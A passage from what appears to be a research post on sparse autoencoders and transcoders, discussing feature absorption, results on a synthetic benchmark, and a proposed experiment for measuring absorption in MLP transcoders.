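Here the rows of $D$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a constant vector. About 34 features are present on average. SAEs with 4,096 latents train on 200 million of these vectors, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one NVIDIA H100 graphics card.

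The incentive to absorb is stronger when a child feature's strength rises and falls with its parent's. A merged latent writes the two features in a fixed ratio, so it fits such data better than data in which their strengths vary independently. It still can't capture variation in the child's strength that doesn't track the parent's.

Among the SAEs tested, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents by two measures, despite poor reconstruction. Their latents reached an F1 of about 0.88 as detectors of the true features. Linear probes trained on the same vectors reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the vectors contained the information needed to detect those features. As in real models, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. These averages include every kind of missed feature, so they don't isolate absorption.

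The generator produces single vectors, which are enough for an SAE but not for a transcoder. Extending it looks straightforward. The same list of strengths could produce both an input and an output:

$$x = D_{\text{in}}^\top c + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad y = D_{\text{out}}^\top g(c) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The function $g$ determines what the MLP writes. In the first case, $g$ leaves $c$ unchanged, so the MLP writes both parent and child. In the second case, $g$ sets the parent's strength to zero whenever a child is present. The third case uses the same data as the first but trains a skip transcoder, which would show how much of each parent the linear map takes over. To test the Michael Jordan example, $g$ could write an extra feature only when two others are both present.

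An MLP-output SAE would train on $y$, a transcoder on the input-output pairs, and a residual-stream SAE on $x + y$. The measure of absorption would be the recall of each parent's latent when no child is present, minus its recall when one is. A second check would be whether the child's latent writes the parent's direction. If transcoders take as long to train as SAEs, comparing an MLP-output SAE with a transcoder at seven values of L0, with five seeds each, would take about a day on one H100.

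The same data could test the absorption metric. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* has already used SynthSAEBench to test other SAEBench metrics, and included an artificial perfect SAE whose latents fire exactly when the true features are present. It found that worse SAEs scored better on one of these metrics, spurious correlation removal, when many latents were deleted. A perfect transcoder would be just as useful for testing the absorption metric, because its letter latent is correctly off in the second case, so any scoring rule that reports absorption there is wrong.

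Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real models may contain structure nobody has thought to include, and that they don't know how much hierarchy or overlap would be realistic. For transcoders, researchers also don't know how often real MLPs fall into each case. They can estimate this without training a dictionary, by measuring how much of the letter's direction an MLP writes on words like "short" and on other words with the same first letter.
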